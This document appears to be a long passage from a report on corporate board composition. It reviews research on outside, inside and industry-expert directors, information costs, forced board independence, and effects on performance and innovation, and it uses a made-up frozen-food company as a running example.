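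Some indirect evidence suggests that insiders are more useful when their careers do not depend entirely on their boss. *Are All Inside Directors the Same?* (2011) reports that companies whose inside directors also sit on other companies' boards have better operating performance, make better acquisitions and overstate their earnings less often. The difference in performance is larger where monitoring is difficult. These results may partly reflect other boards' preference for executives from successful companies, but share prices also rose when a company's insider gained an outside seat and fell when one gave up a seat. None of these measures concerns safety.

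### The critical information cost

Both models imply that a board should have more outsiders when outsiders can learn about the company more easily. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, summarize the theory as a single threshold. They let *C* be the outsiders' information cost and assume that a rise in *C* lowers a company's value more if outsiders control the board than if insiders do. Outsider control is then better for shareholders when *C* is below a critical value, *C*\*, and insider control is better when *C* is above it. Neither Raheja nor Harris and Raviv prove that this threshold exists.

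In the earlier made-up example, suppose there are two outside directors and the board now has to make the cold store decision itself. If insiders control the board, they overbuild, which costs shareholders $3 million. If outsiders control it, they make the right decision when informed and guess when uninformed, and guessing costs $8 million. Outsider control is better as long as the chance that neither director learns enough is below three in eight.

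When studying costs $2,000, both directors study, which leaves a 25% chance that both fail and an expected loss of $2 million. Once the cost passes $2,500, each director studies less often. The expected loss reaches $3 million at a cost of about $3,060, which is therefore the critical information cost. Above $5,000, nobody studies and the loss is the full $8 million. With ten outside directors instead of two, free-riding lowers the critical cost to about $2,070.

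Duchin and colleagues also allow for a chief executive who enjoys having insiders in control. She will keep an insider-controlled board at some companies where *C* is below *C*\*, so outsiders would do better. Forcing outsider control on every company then raises value at those companies and lowers it where *C* is above *C*\*, which is why the compulsory American rules of 2002 and 2003 make a good test.

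The threshold in the example exists only because uninformed outsiders insist on making the decision themselves. If they could delegate it to the insiders, as in Harris and Raviv's model, outsider control would never cost shareholders more than the $3 million that insider control costs. Outsiders would also study the firm less, because an informed board would save only $3 million, and none would study if it cost more than $1,875. Harris and Raviv likewise find that shareholders often do not care who controls the board when learning is too expensive for outsiders to attempt.

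Real boards seem to defer to management often, since those in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study of board minutes rarely disagreed with the chief executive. At a company that is hard to understand, outsiders may therefore be more likely to leave decisions to management than to make bad ones themselves. Shareholders may be no worse off than under insider control, but a board that defers whenever it does not understand something is not overseeing risk.

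### Choosing the mix of directors and the evidence

Outside directors in Harris and Raviv's model never try to find out what the insiders know. In Baldenius, Melumad and Meng's model, some directors, called monitors, try to uncover the chief executive's private information, while others, called advisers, look for new information that she does not have. For a given board size, more monitors means fewer advisers. If the monitors succeed, the chief executive can no longer overspend, because the board would veto it.

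While the chief executive's bias is small, the board leaves decisions to her, and shareholders add monitors as the bias grows. Past a certain point, the board does better to make the decisions itself. It can then use its own information in full, so advisers become more valuable and the best share of monitors on the board drops. If the bias grows further, the share rises again.

The chief executive may want more monitors on the board than shareholders do. A board full of monitors has few ideas of its own, so it is more willing to leave the decision to her, and she prefers making the decision under scrutiny to having the board make it. Baldenius, Melumad and Meng conclude that rules requiring more monitoring can help shareholders only when her bias is small. They also warn against equating outsiders with monitors, because a former entrepreneur on the board is more likely to advise and a former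 regulator more likely to monitor.

In *How CEO-Friendly Should Boards With Limited Attention Be?* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2021), directors can investigate a project themselves, but doing so takes time and attention. As in Gregor and Michaeli's 2024 model, the chief executive designs the evidence the directors see, and she favours some projects that would lose shareholders money. She makes her report just precise enough that the directors do not think it worth looking further.

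The board never investigates, but the report is more informative than it would be if the board could not investigate. Here too, a less friendly board gets a more precise report, contrary to what Adams and Ferreira predict.

Gregor and Michaeli nevertheless expect more friendly boards where learning is costly, for example in young industries or where directors sit on several boards. Unfriendly directors get less out of each project they approve, so they may turn down the seat, and shareholders may have to settle for friendlier ones. Like the other models, theirs predicts less independent boards at companies that are hard to understand, but because suitable directors are harder to recruit. It also predicts that shareholders of those companies earn lower returns on investment.

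## Do outside directors help more when information about the firm is cheap?

In 2010, Duchin and colleagues published the best-known test of whether the effect of outside directors depends on how hard it is to learn about the company. They found that adding outsiders raised profits, Tobin's Q and share returns where information was easy to get, and lowered all three where it was hard to get. The study did not measure safety.

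Later work has weakened the case. *The Trouble with Instruments* (Atanasov and Black, 2021) re-examined the study and concluded that its experiment could not support estimates like these. Two other studies found that forcing boards to become more independent lowered profits on average. They offer some evidence that it does more harm where information about the firm is hard to get, but none that it helps where information is easy to get.

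### Companies that had to change their boards

Duchin and colleagues needed board changes that were not caused by the companies' own performance. They used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement that audit committees be fully independent, which came after the stock exchanges tightened their own rules in 1999. A company whose audit committee still included an insider or someone with business ties to the company in 2000 would soon have to replace that person.

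The rule covered only the committee, but it also raised the share of outside directors on whole boards. Over the next five years, that share rose by much more at companies that fell short in 2000 than at companies that already complied. Presumably some of the companies that fell short had too few independent directors to fill the committee and had to recruit.

Duchin and colleagues studied about a thousand US listed companies, most of them fairly large. They measured each company's return on assets and Tobin's Q in 2000 and 2005, and its share returns between those years. They then used a two-step method called instrumental variables.

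As a made-up example, suppose the companies that fell short raised their share of outsiders by 12 percentage points, and the companies that complied raised theirs by 2. Falling short therefore led to 10 extra points, or one seat on a board of ten. Suppose also that return on assets rose by half a point at the companies that fell short and dropped by half a point at the others. The method attributes the whole one-point difference to the extra seat.

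To bring in information cost, Duchin and colleagues estimated an equation of this form:

Δ*V* = βΔ*I* + γ(Δ*I* × *C*) + other factors

Here Δ*V* is the change in a company's performance, Δ*I* is the change in its share of outsiders that the rule predicts, and *C* is its information cost. The effect of more outsiders is β + γ*C*. If the theory is right, β is positive and γ is negative, so outsiders help when *C* is low and hurt performance once *C* passes the critical information cost.

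### Measuring information cost

Nobody can observe how hard it is for a director to learn about a company. Duchin and colleagues used the work of stock analysts instead, because analysts are also outsiders trying to understand the company. They took three measures:

- the number of analysts who forecast the company's earnings, since more analysts usually means that more information is available;
- forecast error, the gap between the analysts' average forecast and what the company went on to report;
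- forecast disagreement, the spread of the analysts' forecasts around their average.

Suppose five analysts expect the frozen-food company to earn $1.90, $1.95, $2.00, $2.05 and $2.10 a share next quarter, and it reports $1.80. The forecast error is 20 cents, and the analysts' disagreement, measured as a standard deviation, is about 8 cents. Duchin and colleagues divided both figures by the company's assets, to compare companies of different sizes, and averaged them over the year. They then ranked the companies on each of the three measures, averaged the ranks and scaled the result into an index from 0 (easy to learn about) to 1 (hard).

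### The results

*The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) reports published estimates for the quarter of companies with the lowest information cost and the quarter with the highest. The table shows the effect of raising the share of independent directors by ten percentage points.

| Information cost | Return on assets | Tobin's Q | Yearly share return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +1.3 points | +8.1% | +3.8 points |
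| Midway between the two | −0.2 points | −3.9% | +0.7 points |
| Highest quarter | −1.7 points | −15.8% | −2.4 points |

The middle row, for a company midway between the two groups, is the average of the other two because the equation assumes that the effect changes in a straight line as the index rises. On the same assumption, the effect on return on assets reaches zero a little less than halfway from the easy group to the hard group, the effect on Tobin's Q about a third of the way, and the effect on share returns about three-fifths of the way. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that a critical information cost exists than it does for any particular level.

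Duchin and colleagues got similar results when they looked at whether outsiders held a majority of the board instead of how many seats they had. To check whether the new directors' expertise could explain the results, they controlled for financial expertise, academic posts, and executive or consulting jobs at other companies. The results held, and expertise itself had no significant effect on performance.

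Tung takes this as a sign that outside directors matter more as monitors than as advisers, since expertise should help most with advice. That inference is weak for firm-specific knowledge because these kinds of expertise are all general.

### How opposite effects cancel out

When Duchin and colleagues left information cost out of their model, adding outsiders had no statistically significant effect on any of the three measures. Suppose an extra outsider raises return on assets by 1.3 points at half the companies in a sample and lowers it by 1.7 points at the other half. The average effect is a loss of 0.2 points, which a researcher could easily mistake for no effect, even though the extra director changed returns at every company.

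This offers a new explanation for why earlier studies found no link between outside directors and performance. Gains at some companies may have cancelled out losses at others. But companies choose their own boards, which could also have affected those results. Or outsiders may make little difference at most companies, which would produce the same average.

In theory, the gains and losses need not balance. If three quarters of the companies in a sample were hard to learn about, the same effects would produce an average loss of about one point. A null result for American companies in the early 2000s is therefore weak evidence of the average effect in another country or among smaller companies.

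### Whether companies choose boards to match

If outside directors do harm at companies that are hard to understand, those companies should choose fewer of them, and they do, but only slightly fewer. Tung reports that, by one of Duchin and colleagues' estimates, independent directors' share of the board was 2.7 percentage points lower in the quarter of companies with the highest information cost than in the quarter with the lowest. On a board of ten, that is about a quarter of a seat.

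Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, list several other studies that found fewer independent directors where outsiders have more trouble getting information. They also mention that one could expect the opposite, because monitoring could be most useful where managers can hide the most, but the data in the studies they review do not support this prediction.

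The tendency of companies to have more outside directors when information about them is easy to get is weaker evidence that boards are well chosen than it looks. In Duchin and colleagues' model, even a chief executive who enjoys having insiders in control accepts more outsiders in that case, because she also cares somewhat about the company's value. The pattern would therefore appear whether or not boards were well chosen. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since Armstrong and colleagues found that companies became more transparent after rules forced them to add independent directors.

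A difference of a quarter of a seat is hard to reconcile with the size of the estimated effects. If one extra outsider reduced a company's Tobin's Q by 15.8%, the companies most at risk would have had strong reasons to keep outsiders off the board, and their shareholders would have had strong reasons to let them. Perhaps most boards are far from what would suit their shareholders, or the effects are smaller than the study suggests.

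### Whether the directors caused the difference

The experiment assumes that the rule affected companies only by adding outside directors. Atanasov and Black (2015), in *Shock-Based Causal Inference in Corporate Finance and Accounting Research*, call this the "only through" condition and say that researchers often neglect it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also introduced new rules on accounting oversight, auditors, disclosure and fraud. Every company in the sample faced these, so their general cost should not matter. But companies with insiders on the audit committee may have had weaker financial controls, which would have cost more to fix. If these repairs cost most at companies that were hard to follow, the experiment would wrongly count the expense as an effect of adding outside directors.

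The audit committee could also have affected reported profits directly. A stricter committee may stop managers from inflating earnings, which lowers the reported return on assets without costing shareholders anything. Managers probably have more room to inflate earnings at a company that analysts find hard to follow, so this could explain part of the fall in reported profits there. It explains the fall in Tobin's Q less well, unless investors had believed the inflated figures.

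The condition becomes harder to defend as researchers reuse the same rules. If forced independence made companies more transparent, as Armstrong and colleagues report, share prices may have moved partly because investors had more information, regardless of what the directors decided. Any further effect traced to the rules is another way the rules could have changed performance.

Timing is another difficulty, because the comparison starts at the end of 2000, when technology shares were already falling, and they fell much further over the next two years. Young technology companies with powerful founders may have had insiders on their audit committees, unpredictable earnings and overpriced shares. Tobin's Q at these companies would have dropped by 2005 whoever sat on the board, and the drop would have looked like harm from outsiders where information is hard to obtain. Duchin and colleagues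 controlled for industry and company size, which removes the average fall in each industry but not a steeper fall among its most overpriced companies.

The estimates for Tobin's Q are also suspiciously large. They imply that at a company with assets of $100 million and a market value of $150 million, adding one more outsider to a board of ten would raise the company's value by about $12 million if the company were easy to learn about, and lower it by about $24 million if it were hard. Yet boards seldom disagree with the chief executive, so one more vote should seldom change a decision. The effect on return on assets is easier to believe. British companies that added outsiders after the Cadbury Report gained about 1.8 points relative to their peers, similar to the gain Duchin and colleagues found at companies that were easy to learn about.

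Atanasov and Black (2021) make the most damaging criticism. They looked for studies that used a rule change in this way and re-examined three of the apparently strongest, including the one by Duchin and colleagues. They first matched the companies affected by the rule with comparison companies on measurable characteristics, dropping any company that had no counterpart in the other group.

After this step, falling short of the rule no longer reliably predicted a larger rise in the share of outsiders. The method divides the difference in performance by the difference in outsiders, so when the difference in outsiders is close to zero, small chance differences in performance can produce very large estimated effects. In the made-up example, if the companies that fell short had gained one extra point of outsiders instead of ten, with the same one-point difference in return on assets, the estimated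 effect per point of outsiders would have been ten times as large.

They also found that in all three studies the two groups were already diverging before the rule took effect, either in performance or in other important characteristics. Some of the difference in 2005 could therefore have come from an existing trend.

Their result does not show that outside directors have no effect, because dropping companies shrinks the sample, which by itself makes any relationship harder to detect. Duchin and colleagues posted comments on an earlier version of the criticism in November 2015. *The Trouble with Instruments*, the published version, lists those comments among its references but still judges the experiment unusable.

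Most other studies of boards are no better. In their 2015 survey, Atanasov and Black counted 863 empirical studies of corporate governance from 2001 to 2011, of which only 75 used an outside event such as a change in the law. They thought even an imperfect study of this kind would often be more convincing than the alternatives. Duchin and colleagues' work is still a better test than a plain comparison of boards and profits, but the numbers in the table are too uncertain for any particular company to rely on.

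### Other studies of forced independence

*Changes in corporate governance* (Tosun, 2021) compares listed US companies that fell short of the exchanges' 2003 requirement for a majority of independent directors with companies that already met it. It covers 1998 to 2009, before and after the requirement, and takes into account how much each company changed its board.

Forced increases in board independence lowered return on assets, sales growth and asset turnover (sales divided by assets), and larger increases did more harm. Voluntary increases before 2003 were associated with better performance, although companies presumably made those when it suited them.

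Some of these results fit the information-cost theory. The losses were larger at high-tech companies, companies with high research spending and companies with volatile share prices, all of which outsiders probably find hard to understand. But they were also larger in wholesale and retail, and at small companies with one line of business, which should be among the easiest to understand. Companies with heavy debts or little cash also lost more, and there the cost of recruiting directors and reorganizing the board seems a likelier explanation than the directors' ignorance.

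Tosun also found that business risk rose at the companies that had to change their boards. One suggested reason is that they picked directors who looked independent but would not object to risk-taking. If so, a rule meant to strengthen oversight weakened it at some companies. The study has no data on what the directors objected to, and business risk here means financial risk, not danger to workers or the public.

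Tosun's average loss contradicts Duchin and colleagues' average effect of about zero. The two studies used different rules and periods, and Tosun's includes the financial crisis. Company size may also matter, since Duchin and colleagues studied mostly larger companies and Tosun found greater harm at small ones. Tosun's review describes conflicting earlier research on small companies. One study found that the Sarbanes-Oxley requirements lowered the value of small and young companies, while another found that small Canadian companies subject to the Act gained market value.

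Both American studies share a weakness. Atanasov and Black re-examined one paper that relied on the same rule changes, and found that other papers relying on them had the same problems. Tosun offers some reassurance, reporting that the two groups followed similar paths before 2003 and that tests using false dates for the rule showed no effect.

Meng, Padgett and Clements (2017), in *Independent directors, information cost and foreign ownership in Chinese companies*, used changes in Chinese regulation between 1999 and 2005, so their evidence does not depend on the American rules. Independent directors lowered return on assets and earnings per share overall, and lowered them more where information costs were high. This agrees with Duchin and colleagues that independent directors do worse where information costs are higher, but it does not support the claim that outsiders raise profits at companies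 that are easy to learn about.

Black, Kim and Nasev (2020) applied several research designs to a reform of company boards in Korea. Apart from a change in sales growth, they found no convincing evidence that the reform affected the outcomes they studied. However, some of the simpler designs, including the instrumental variables that Duchin and colleagues used, could produce apparent effects that were probably spurious.

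### What analysts' forecasts leave out

All three of Duchin and colleagues' measures depend on how well analysts forecast the next quarter's earnings or on how many analysts make forecasts. Tung points out that companies influence these measures through how much earnings guidance they give analysts, so an index of information cost partly reflects how open managers choose to be with outsiders. Tung also cites evidence that Indian companies improved their accounting when foreign banks entered their local markets, probably because they wanted better loan terms.

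Directors can also see much more than analysts, since they read internal budgets, question managers and can ask the auditors for help. A company that analysts find hard to understand may be clear enough to its own board, in which case the index overstates the directors' difficulty. Earnings can also be unpredictable because the business itself is, and then outside directors may be at no disadvantage because insiders can't forecast earnings any better.

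The opposite mistake, treating a company as easier to learn about than it is, is more serious for risk oversight. The frozen-food company might have steady sales and dozens of analysts whose earnings forecasts agree to within a cent, which would put it among the easiest companies to learn about. The night shift could still be switching off the alarm. Earnings would stay predictable until the food spoiled, so the forecasts would give the outside directors no reason to ask about the alarm.

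## Do research-intensive firms benefit from having more insiders on the board?

Companies that spend heavily on research and development (R&D) are among the hardest for outsiders to learn about. If outside directors do worse where information is hard to get, these companies should gain the most from having insiders on the board. A few studies suggest that they do, though the evidence is thin and the benefit depends a good deal on which insiders serve. It is less clear whether independent directors hold back research itself, because the studies measure different things.

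### Why research depends on inside knowledge

Suppose the frozen-food company opens a laboratory to develop a faster way of freezing vegetables. Outside directors could judge the plan for a second cold store by looking at the first one or a competitor's, but nobody has used this freezing process before. The head of research tells the board that the latest trial succeeded, but she knows that two earlier trials failed and that this one worked only because the team used unusually small peas.

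The directors cannot judge a project by waiting for its results, because research can take years to pay off and good, well-run projects often fail. The company also has good reason to keep its research process secret from competitors, so it publishes little, and the directors get less help from analysts, journalists and outside scientists than they would with an ordinary investment. Motohashi, Takada and Tseng (2025) describe a similar problem with investors, who are hard to convince that a project is good because research is slow, specialized and uncertain.

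Insiders do not know everything about research either. For example, nobody knows yet whether the freezing process will work in a full-sized factory. The head of research knows what her team has tried, but she may be too attached to the project to say when it should end. An outside director who knows nothing about freezing can still ask what result would make the company stop.

### Whether insiders add value

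Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards*, examined whether different boards suit different companies. They singled out R&D-intensive companies, which spend a lot on research relative to their size. For example, a company with $100 million of assets that spends $10 million a year on research is far more R&D-intensive than one with $10 billion of assets that spends $50 million.

The R&D-intensive companies had a higher share of insiders on their boards, and their Tobin's Q rose with that share. Complex companies, which need more advice, had larger boards with more outside directors, and their Q rose with board size because of those outsiders. A complex company therefore doesn't necessarily need more insiders, since outsiders can bring experience from elsewhere, though not knowledge of the company's own research.

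Coles and colleagues claim only "some evidence" that research-intensive firms benefit from having more insiders on the board. There is good reason for caution, because companies choose their own boards. A chief executive whose research has paid off may have enough bargaining power to keep her colleagues on the board, in which case the firm's success would be the cause of the insiders' presence, not the result.

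Tobin's Q is also an awkward measure for research companies. American accounting rules treat most research spending as an expense, so its value doesn't appear among the company's assets. Suppose two companies each have $100 million of assets and invest another $50 million, and investors think both investments are worth what they cost. The one that builds a factory now has assets of $150 million, a market value of $150 million and a Q of 1.0. The one that pays for research has the same market value but still has assets of $100 million, so its Q is 1.5. Comparing research companies only with each other reduces this problem, but those that have done more research, or more successful research, will still have a higher Q whoever sits on their boards.

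Tosun's study of forced board independence also suggests that research-intensive firms benefit from having more insiders, since the losses were larger at companies with high research spending. But the losses were also larger in retail, so the two studies together are only modest evidence.

### What intense monitoring costs

How outside directors spend their time might also affect research. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011), in *The costs of intense board monitoring*, call a board monitoring-intensive if most of its independent directors sit on at least two of the three main monitoring committees (audit, compensation and nominating).

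Such boards were already common before the American reforms reserved these committees for independent directors, and they became more common afterwards. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight* reports that 48% of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies of all sizes, had one in 2000, compared with 65% in 2004 and 61% in 2011. In a random sample of 40 large companies, the three committees together met an average of 12 times in 2000 and 19 times in 2011.

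Faleye and colleagues studied S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2006 and found that monitoring-intensive boards were better monitors in three ways. They were more likely to replace the chief executive after weak financial results, and they gave chief executives less pay above the expected level. Their companies' reported profits also relied less on discretionary accruals, the part of profit that depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay.

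The same companies made worse acquisitions and took longer to complete them. They also spent less on research and received lower-quality patents. Their average Tobin's Q was significantly lower, so by this measure the losses outweighed the gains. These losses were all larger at companies that needed more advice.

Faleye and colleagues attribute the drop in innovation to the chief executive's caution rather than the directors' ignorance. They argue that a chief executive takes on risky research only if she expects the board to tolerate expensive failures. If she sees the directors mainly as judges, she will prefer routine projects that are likely to work. Adding the head of research to the board might make the directors better informed, but the chief executive would still fear losing her job over a failed project.

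Research on shareholder lawsuits supports this explanation. Some American states passed "universal demand" laws, which made managers harder to sue by requiring shareholders to ask the board to act before suing on the company's behalf. The laws gave directors no new information, but Lin, Liu and Manso (2018) found that after they passed, companies spent more on research and produced more patents that drew on new knowledge or opened up new classes of technology.

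Faleye and colleagues' comparison has the usual weakness that companies partly choose how to staff their committees. A company in trouble may load its independent directors with monitoring work and cut its research budget at the same time. The gains they found are also in areas where directors get standard information, such as accounts and pay surveys, so they are not evidence that the same directors were any better at overseeing research.

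The share of board work done in committees also affects how much inside directors contribute. *The changing nature of corporate board activity* reports that committees carried out 36% of board activity before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and 47% afterwards, in data covering 1996 to 2010. Boards were also more active overall, so directors did more of their work without insiders present. A company could therefore keep the same number of insiders on its board and still hear less from them. The change in board activity does not appear to have added value.

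### More patents in familiar areas

Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017), in *Independent boards and innovation*, used regulatory changes to study companies that moved to independent boards. These companies then obtained more patents, and their patents received more citations in total. But the new patents were in technologies that were already crowded or familiar to the company. The extra citations went mainly to moderately cited patents, while the numbers of uncited and highly cited patents did not change significantly.

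Researchers count patents at both extremes because exploration tends to produce them. A company that tries something new will often end up with a patent nobody uses, and now and then with one that everybody builds on. Here is a made-up example of what Balsmeier and colleagues found:

| Patents | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Never cited | 2 | 2 |
| Cited 10 times each | 6 | 9 |
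| Cited 100 times each | 2 | 2 |
| Total patents | 10 | 13 |
| Total citations | 260 | 290 |
| Citations per patent | 26 | 22 |

The company has become more productive but no more adventurous. The patents are consistent with two explanations. Independent directors may push managers to work harder but be able to judge only projects that resemble earlier ones, or managers who feel watched may choose projects that are unlikely to fail.

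Atanasov and Black's objections to using the American reforms as an experiment apply to Balsmeier and colleagues' study too.

Evidence from other countries is more favourable to independence. Ahmad and Kowalewski (2021) compared companies in 40 countries before and after corporate governance reforms. Companies invested more in R&D after the reforms, and rules on board independence and independent audit committees had a greater effect than other rules. The increase was largest in high-tech industries and in health, where, according to the theory, independent directors should struggle most.

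### Whether the studies conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Faleye and colleagues measure how independent directors spend their time, and a board can become more independent and less monitoring-intensive at once. Suppose the frozen-food company has three committees with three seats each. If five independent directors share the nine seats evenly, four of them sit on two committees, and the board is monitoring-intensive. If the company adds four more independent directors, each of the nine needs to sit on only one committee, and the board is no longer monitoring-intensive.

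The results on patents also conflict less than they seem to. In the made-up example, the company's patents and total citations both rose, consistent with Balsmeier and colleagues' findings, but citations per patent fell from 26 to 22. Measured by the average patent, quality declined, consistent with Faleye and colleagues' findings.

The results on research spending are harder to reconcile, since Faleye and colleagues found that it was lower under intense monitoring, while Ahmad and Kowalewski found that it was higher after reforms. Perhaps investors in many of the 40 countries were reluctant to fund companies they did not trust, and the reforms made it easier to raise money for research. Large American companies had less to gain from this. Companies may also spend more on research without doing more exploration. *Director Job Security and Corporate Innovation* concludes from the literature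 as a whole that better governance can promote innovation, but adds that too much pressure from shareholders could push companies towards short-term investments.

Friendliness may matter more than formal independence. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* studies co-opted directors, who joined the board after the chief executive took office and may feel some loyalty to her. Each additional co-opted director was associated with 0.19 more patents a year at a typical company. The association came mainly from co-opted directors who were formally independent. This fits Adams and Ferreira's theory that a chief executive shares more information with a board she does not fear. It also fits a simpler explanation, that chief executives with successful research keep their jobs longer and so appoint more of their directors.

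On balance, the evidence that independent boards reduce innovation in general is weak. There is better evidence that they do not increase exploratory work, and that directors who spend most of their time on monitoring may discourage it. None of these studies directly tests whether adding an insider to a research-intensive firm's board would help.

### Which insiders help

An inside director can inform the outside directors only if she is willing to speak in front of her boss, the chief executive. In *Are All Inside Directors the Same?*, insiders were more useful if they also sat on another company's board and so relied less on the chief executive for their careers. They are also credible replacements for the chief executive, who therefore has a reason to perform.

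Companies with an inside director who also sat on another company's board had operating performance 1.32 percentage points higher, and a market value 8.8% higher relative to book value, than companies whose inside directors had no outside seats. A 2008 draft of *Are All Inside Directors the Same?* looked separately at companies where firm-specific information matters most, judged by their research spending, capital spending and whether they were in a high-tech industry. In those companies, replacing an ordinary insider with one who had an outside seat was associated with operating performance 2.25 points higher, compared with 1.38 points for companies in general.

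At companies with high research spending, ordinary insiders on the board were associated with a higher market value. The association was about half as strong as for insiders who also sat on other companies' boards, and operating performance was no better. Investors may expect benefits that have not yet appeared in profits, or companies with promising research may put more of their executives on the board.

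An outside seat may also just be a sign of an executive's ability. The 2008 draft found that these insiders' companies already performed better before the executives got their first outside seat, which points to talent. The later version argues that the seat itself also improves their incentives, and found no sign that good past performance led companies to have more such insiders. Either way, the benefit is limited. Share prices rose when an insider took a first outside seat, rose less for a second, and fell for a third or later one, probably because investors expected the insider to be too busy.

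Almost half of the companies in the study had an insider other than the chief executive on the board, but only about a tenth of these insiders also sat on another company's board. Companies seem to value insiders with outside seats, though. Between 2001 and 2006, the share of companies with such insiders hardly changed, while the share with insiders who had no outside seat fell significantly.

Many companies went further and kept only the chief executive as an inside director. Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues (2017), in *Home Alone*, conclude that these "lone-insider" boards do not work as intended. Their study covered 1,638 companies from 2003 to 2014 (Wright State University, *Wright State business researchers contribute to study featured in Forbes*, 2017). Chief executives who were the only insider were paid $4.7 million (82%) more than expected given their company's size, industry and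 similar factors. Their companies also performed worse and were about 1.27 times as likely to commit financial misconduct.

Boards on which the chief executive is the only insider look the most independent on paper, but they are not the toughest on pay and accounts. A likely reason is that the outside directors hear about the company from one person. At the frozen-food company, the chief executive would present the research results, the budget for her own pay and the explanation for any bad quarter, and no other executive would be on the board to correct her. However, a powerful chief executive may prefer to be the only insider because she then has no rival on the board. In that case, her power could explain both the board's makeup and her pay.

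Together, the two studies suggest that the first insider on the board besides the chief executive is more valuable than the next few, particularly if she could find a good job elsewhere. Neither study establishes how many insiders a research-intensive firm should have.

### What innovation measures say about risk

*Is R&D Risky?* questions the common practice of treating R&D spending as a sign that a company takes risks. It reports that R&D spending and R&D intensity, which researchers use more or less interchangeably, do not rise and fall together, so they probably measure different things. Researchers also use both as measures of things other than risk. A drop in R&D under a strict board could therefore mean that managers became timid, or that the board stopped them from wasting money.

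Patents are a better measure of results, but companies choose which inventions to patent and keep others secret. Neither measure shows how well a company turns research into sales. The research quotient, which *RQ Innovative Efficiency and Firm Value* tests, is meant to do this by estimating how much a company's output rises when its research spending rises by 1%. The quotient has a low correlation with existing measures of innovation, but it was related to firm value even after the tests controlled for them. A board could therefore appear to harm innovation on one measure and help it on another.

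These measures all concern commercial risk, the chance that the company spends money on research and gets little back. The danger to workers or the public can move in the opposite direction. Many cold stores use ammonia as a refrigerant, which is toxic if it leaks. Suppose the frozen-food company's researchers could either look for a harmless replacement, and probably fail, or make small improvements to the existing system's efficiency. A cautious board would choose the improvements. The company would get several modest patents and a steadier return, but its night-shift workers would still be at risk from an ammonia leak.

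## Can directors from the same industry be both independent and knowledgeable?

A company can add knowledge to its board without adding insiders by appointing an industry-expert independent director, who has worked in the company's industry but has no material tie to the company. For example, a retired executive of a frozen-pizza maker could pass all the stock exchange's independence tests for the frozen-food company's board and would know how frozen food spoils.

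*Do Independent Expert Directors Matter?* (Masulis, Ruzzier and colleagues, 2012) quotes the governance scholar Bob Tricker's view that greater independence usually comes with less knowledge of the company and the industry it works in. The listing rules do not count recent employees, who know the company best, as independent, but they ignore a career spent elsewhere in the industry. An industry expert can therefore qualify as independent under the rules, but whether he will behave independently is an open question.

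### Expert monitors and compromised monitors

Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, set out two opposing hypotheses. Under the expert-monitor hypothesis, industry experts understand what managers tell them and notice when something is odd. Under the compromised-monitor hypothesis, they go easy on managers because they have friends in common, meet at the same trade shows or once faced the same difficulties.

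Say the frozen-food company writes off 1% of its stock each year as spoiled. A finance professor on the audit committee sees a small figure that matches last year's. A director who used to run a similar business knows that 3% is normal and asks how this company does so much better. On stock worth $40 million, the difference adds $800,000 to profit. But if this director has known the chief executive for twenty years and remembers struggling to meet profit targets himself, he may notice the low figure and not ask about it.

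Both hypotheses could be true of the same director, who might notice more than other outsiders but act on less of what they notice. Studies of company results can only measure the net effect of the two.

### What industry experts changed

Wang and colleagues studied S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2007, excluding banks, other financial firms and utilities. They traced the independent directors' careers through more than 13,000 earlier employers. A director counted as an industry expert if he or she had been a director or executive at another company in the same broad industry group. Food processing is a single group, so a former brewery or dog-food executive would count as an expert at the frozen-food company.

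By this definition, about a quarter of independent directors were industry experts. The main results were:

| What the study measured | Where the experts sat | Result with more experts |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals | Audit committee | About a quarter smaller |
| Risk of misstatement, predicted from the accounts | Audit committee | 6.7% lower |
| Deliberate misreporting that the company later corrected | Audit committee | 1.6 percentage points less likely, against an average of 8.4% |
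| Chief executive's pay | Compensation committee | About 6% lower for one more expert on a committee of four |
| Dismissal after poor profits | Whole board | Almost no difference |
| Share-price reaction to buying a company in another industry | Whole board | A 2.1-point disadvantage nearly vanished when half the independent directors knew that industry |

The first three rows compare an audit committee with no industry experts to one where experts hold 40% of the seats. Abnormal accruals are an estimate of discretionary accruals, which Faleye and colleagues also measured, and can be a sign that managers shifted profit between years. At a company with $100 million of assets, abnormal accruals averaged $5 million, and having experts in 40% of the seats was associated with about $3.7 million.

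The accruals result is the best supported because Wang and colleagues compared each company with itself in different years, which rules out permanent differences between companies as the cause. The result for deliberate misreporting did not come from such a comparison and was only marginally significant.

Financial expertise on the audit committee was not related to any of the three reporting measures. Most committees already had a financial expert, so this does not show that accounting knowledge is useless. The listing rules require financial expertise, although only industry experience mattered in this study.

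The dismissals that Wang and colleagues also cite are weak evidence that expert directors are effective monitors. Only 70 chief executives in the sample lost their jobs involuntarily. Low profits raised the chance of dismissal by nearly the same amount whether the board had many experts or few, and the relationship was only barely statistically significant on boards with many experts and not significant on the others.

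The acquisitions result concerns directors' experience in the industry of the company being bought. This experience made no detectable difference when a company bought another in its own industry. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the directors may have helped by giving better advice rather than by blocking bad purchases.

Industry experts did not seem to stop managers from changing the business itself to improve reported profits, for instance by cutting useful spending. Wang and colleagues suggest that audit committees worry less about such changes because they break no accounting rule. These changes matter more for safety than accruals do, because a company that puts off repairs to its refrigeration plant to meet a profit target can endanger its workers without misstating anything.

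### Whether the experts caused the difference

A company that decides to clean up its accounts may appoint an industry expert at the same time. To account for this, Wang and colleagues used the same two-step method as Duchin and colleagues, but with geography rather than a new rule as the outside influence on board appointments. Companies tend to recruit directors locally, so a company with many others from its broad industry nearby should find industry experts more easily. Wang and colleagues counted these neighbours but excluded any in the same narrow line of business, because companies rarely invite executives of direct competitors onto their boards.

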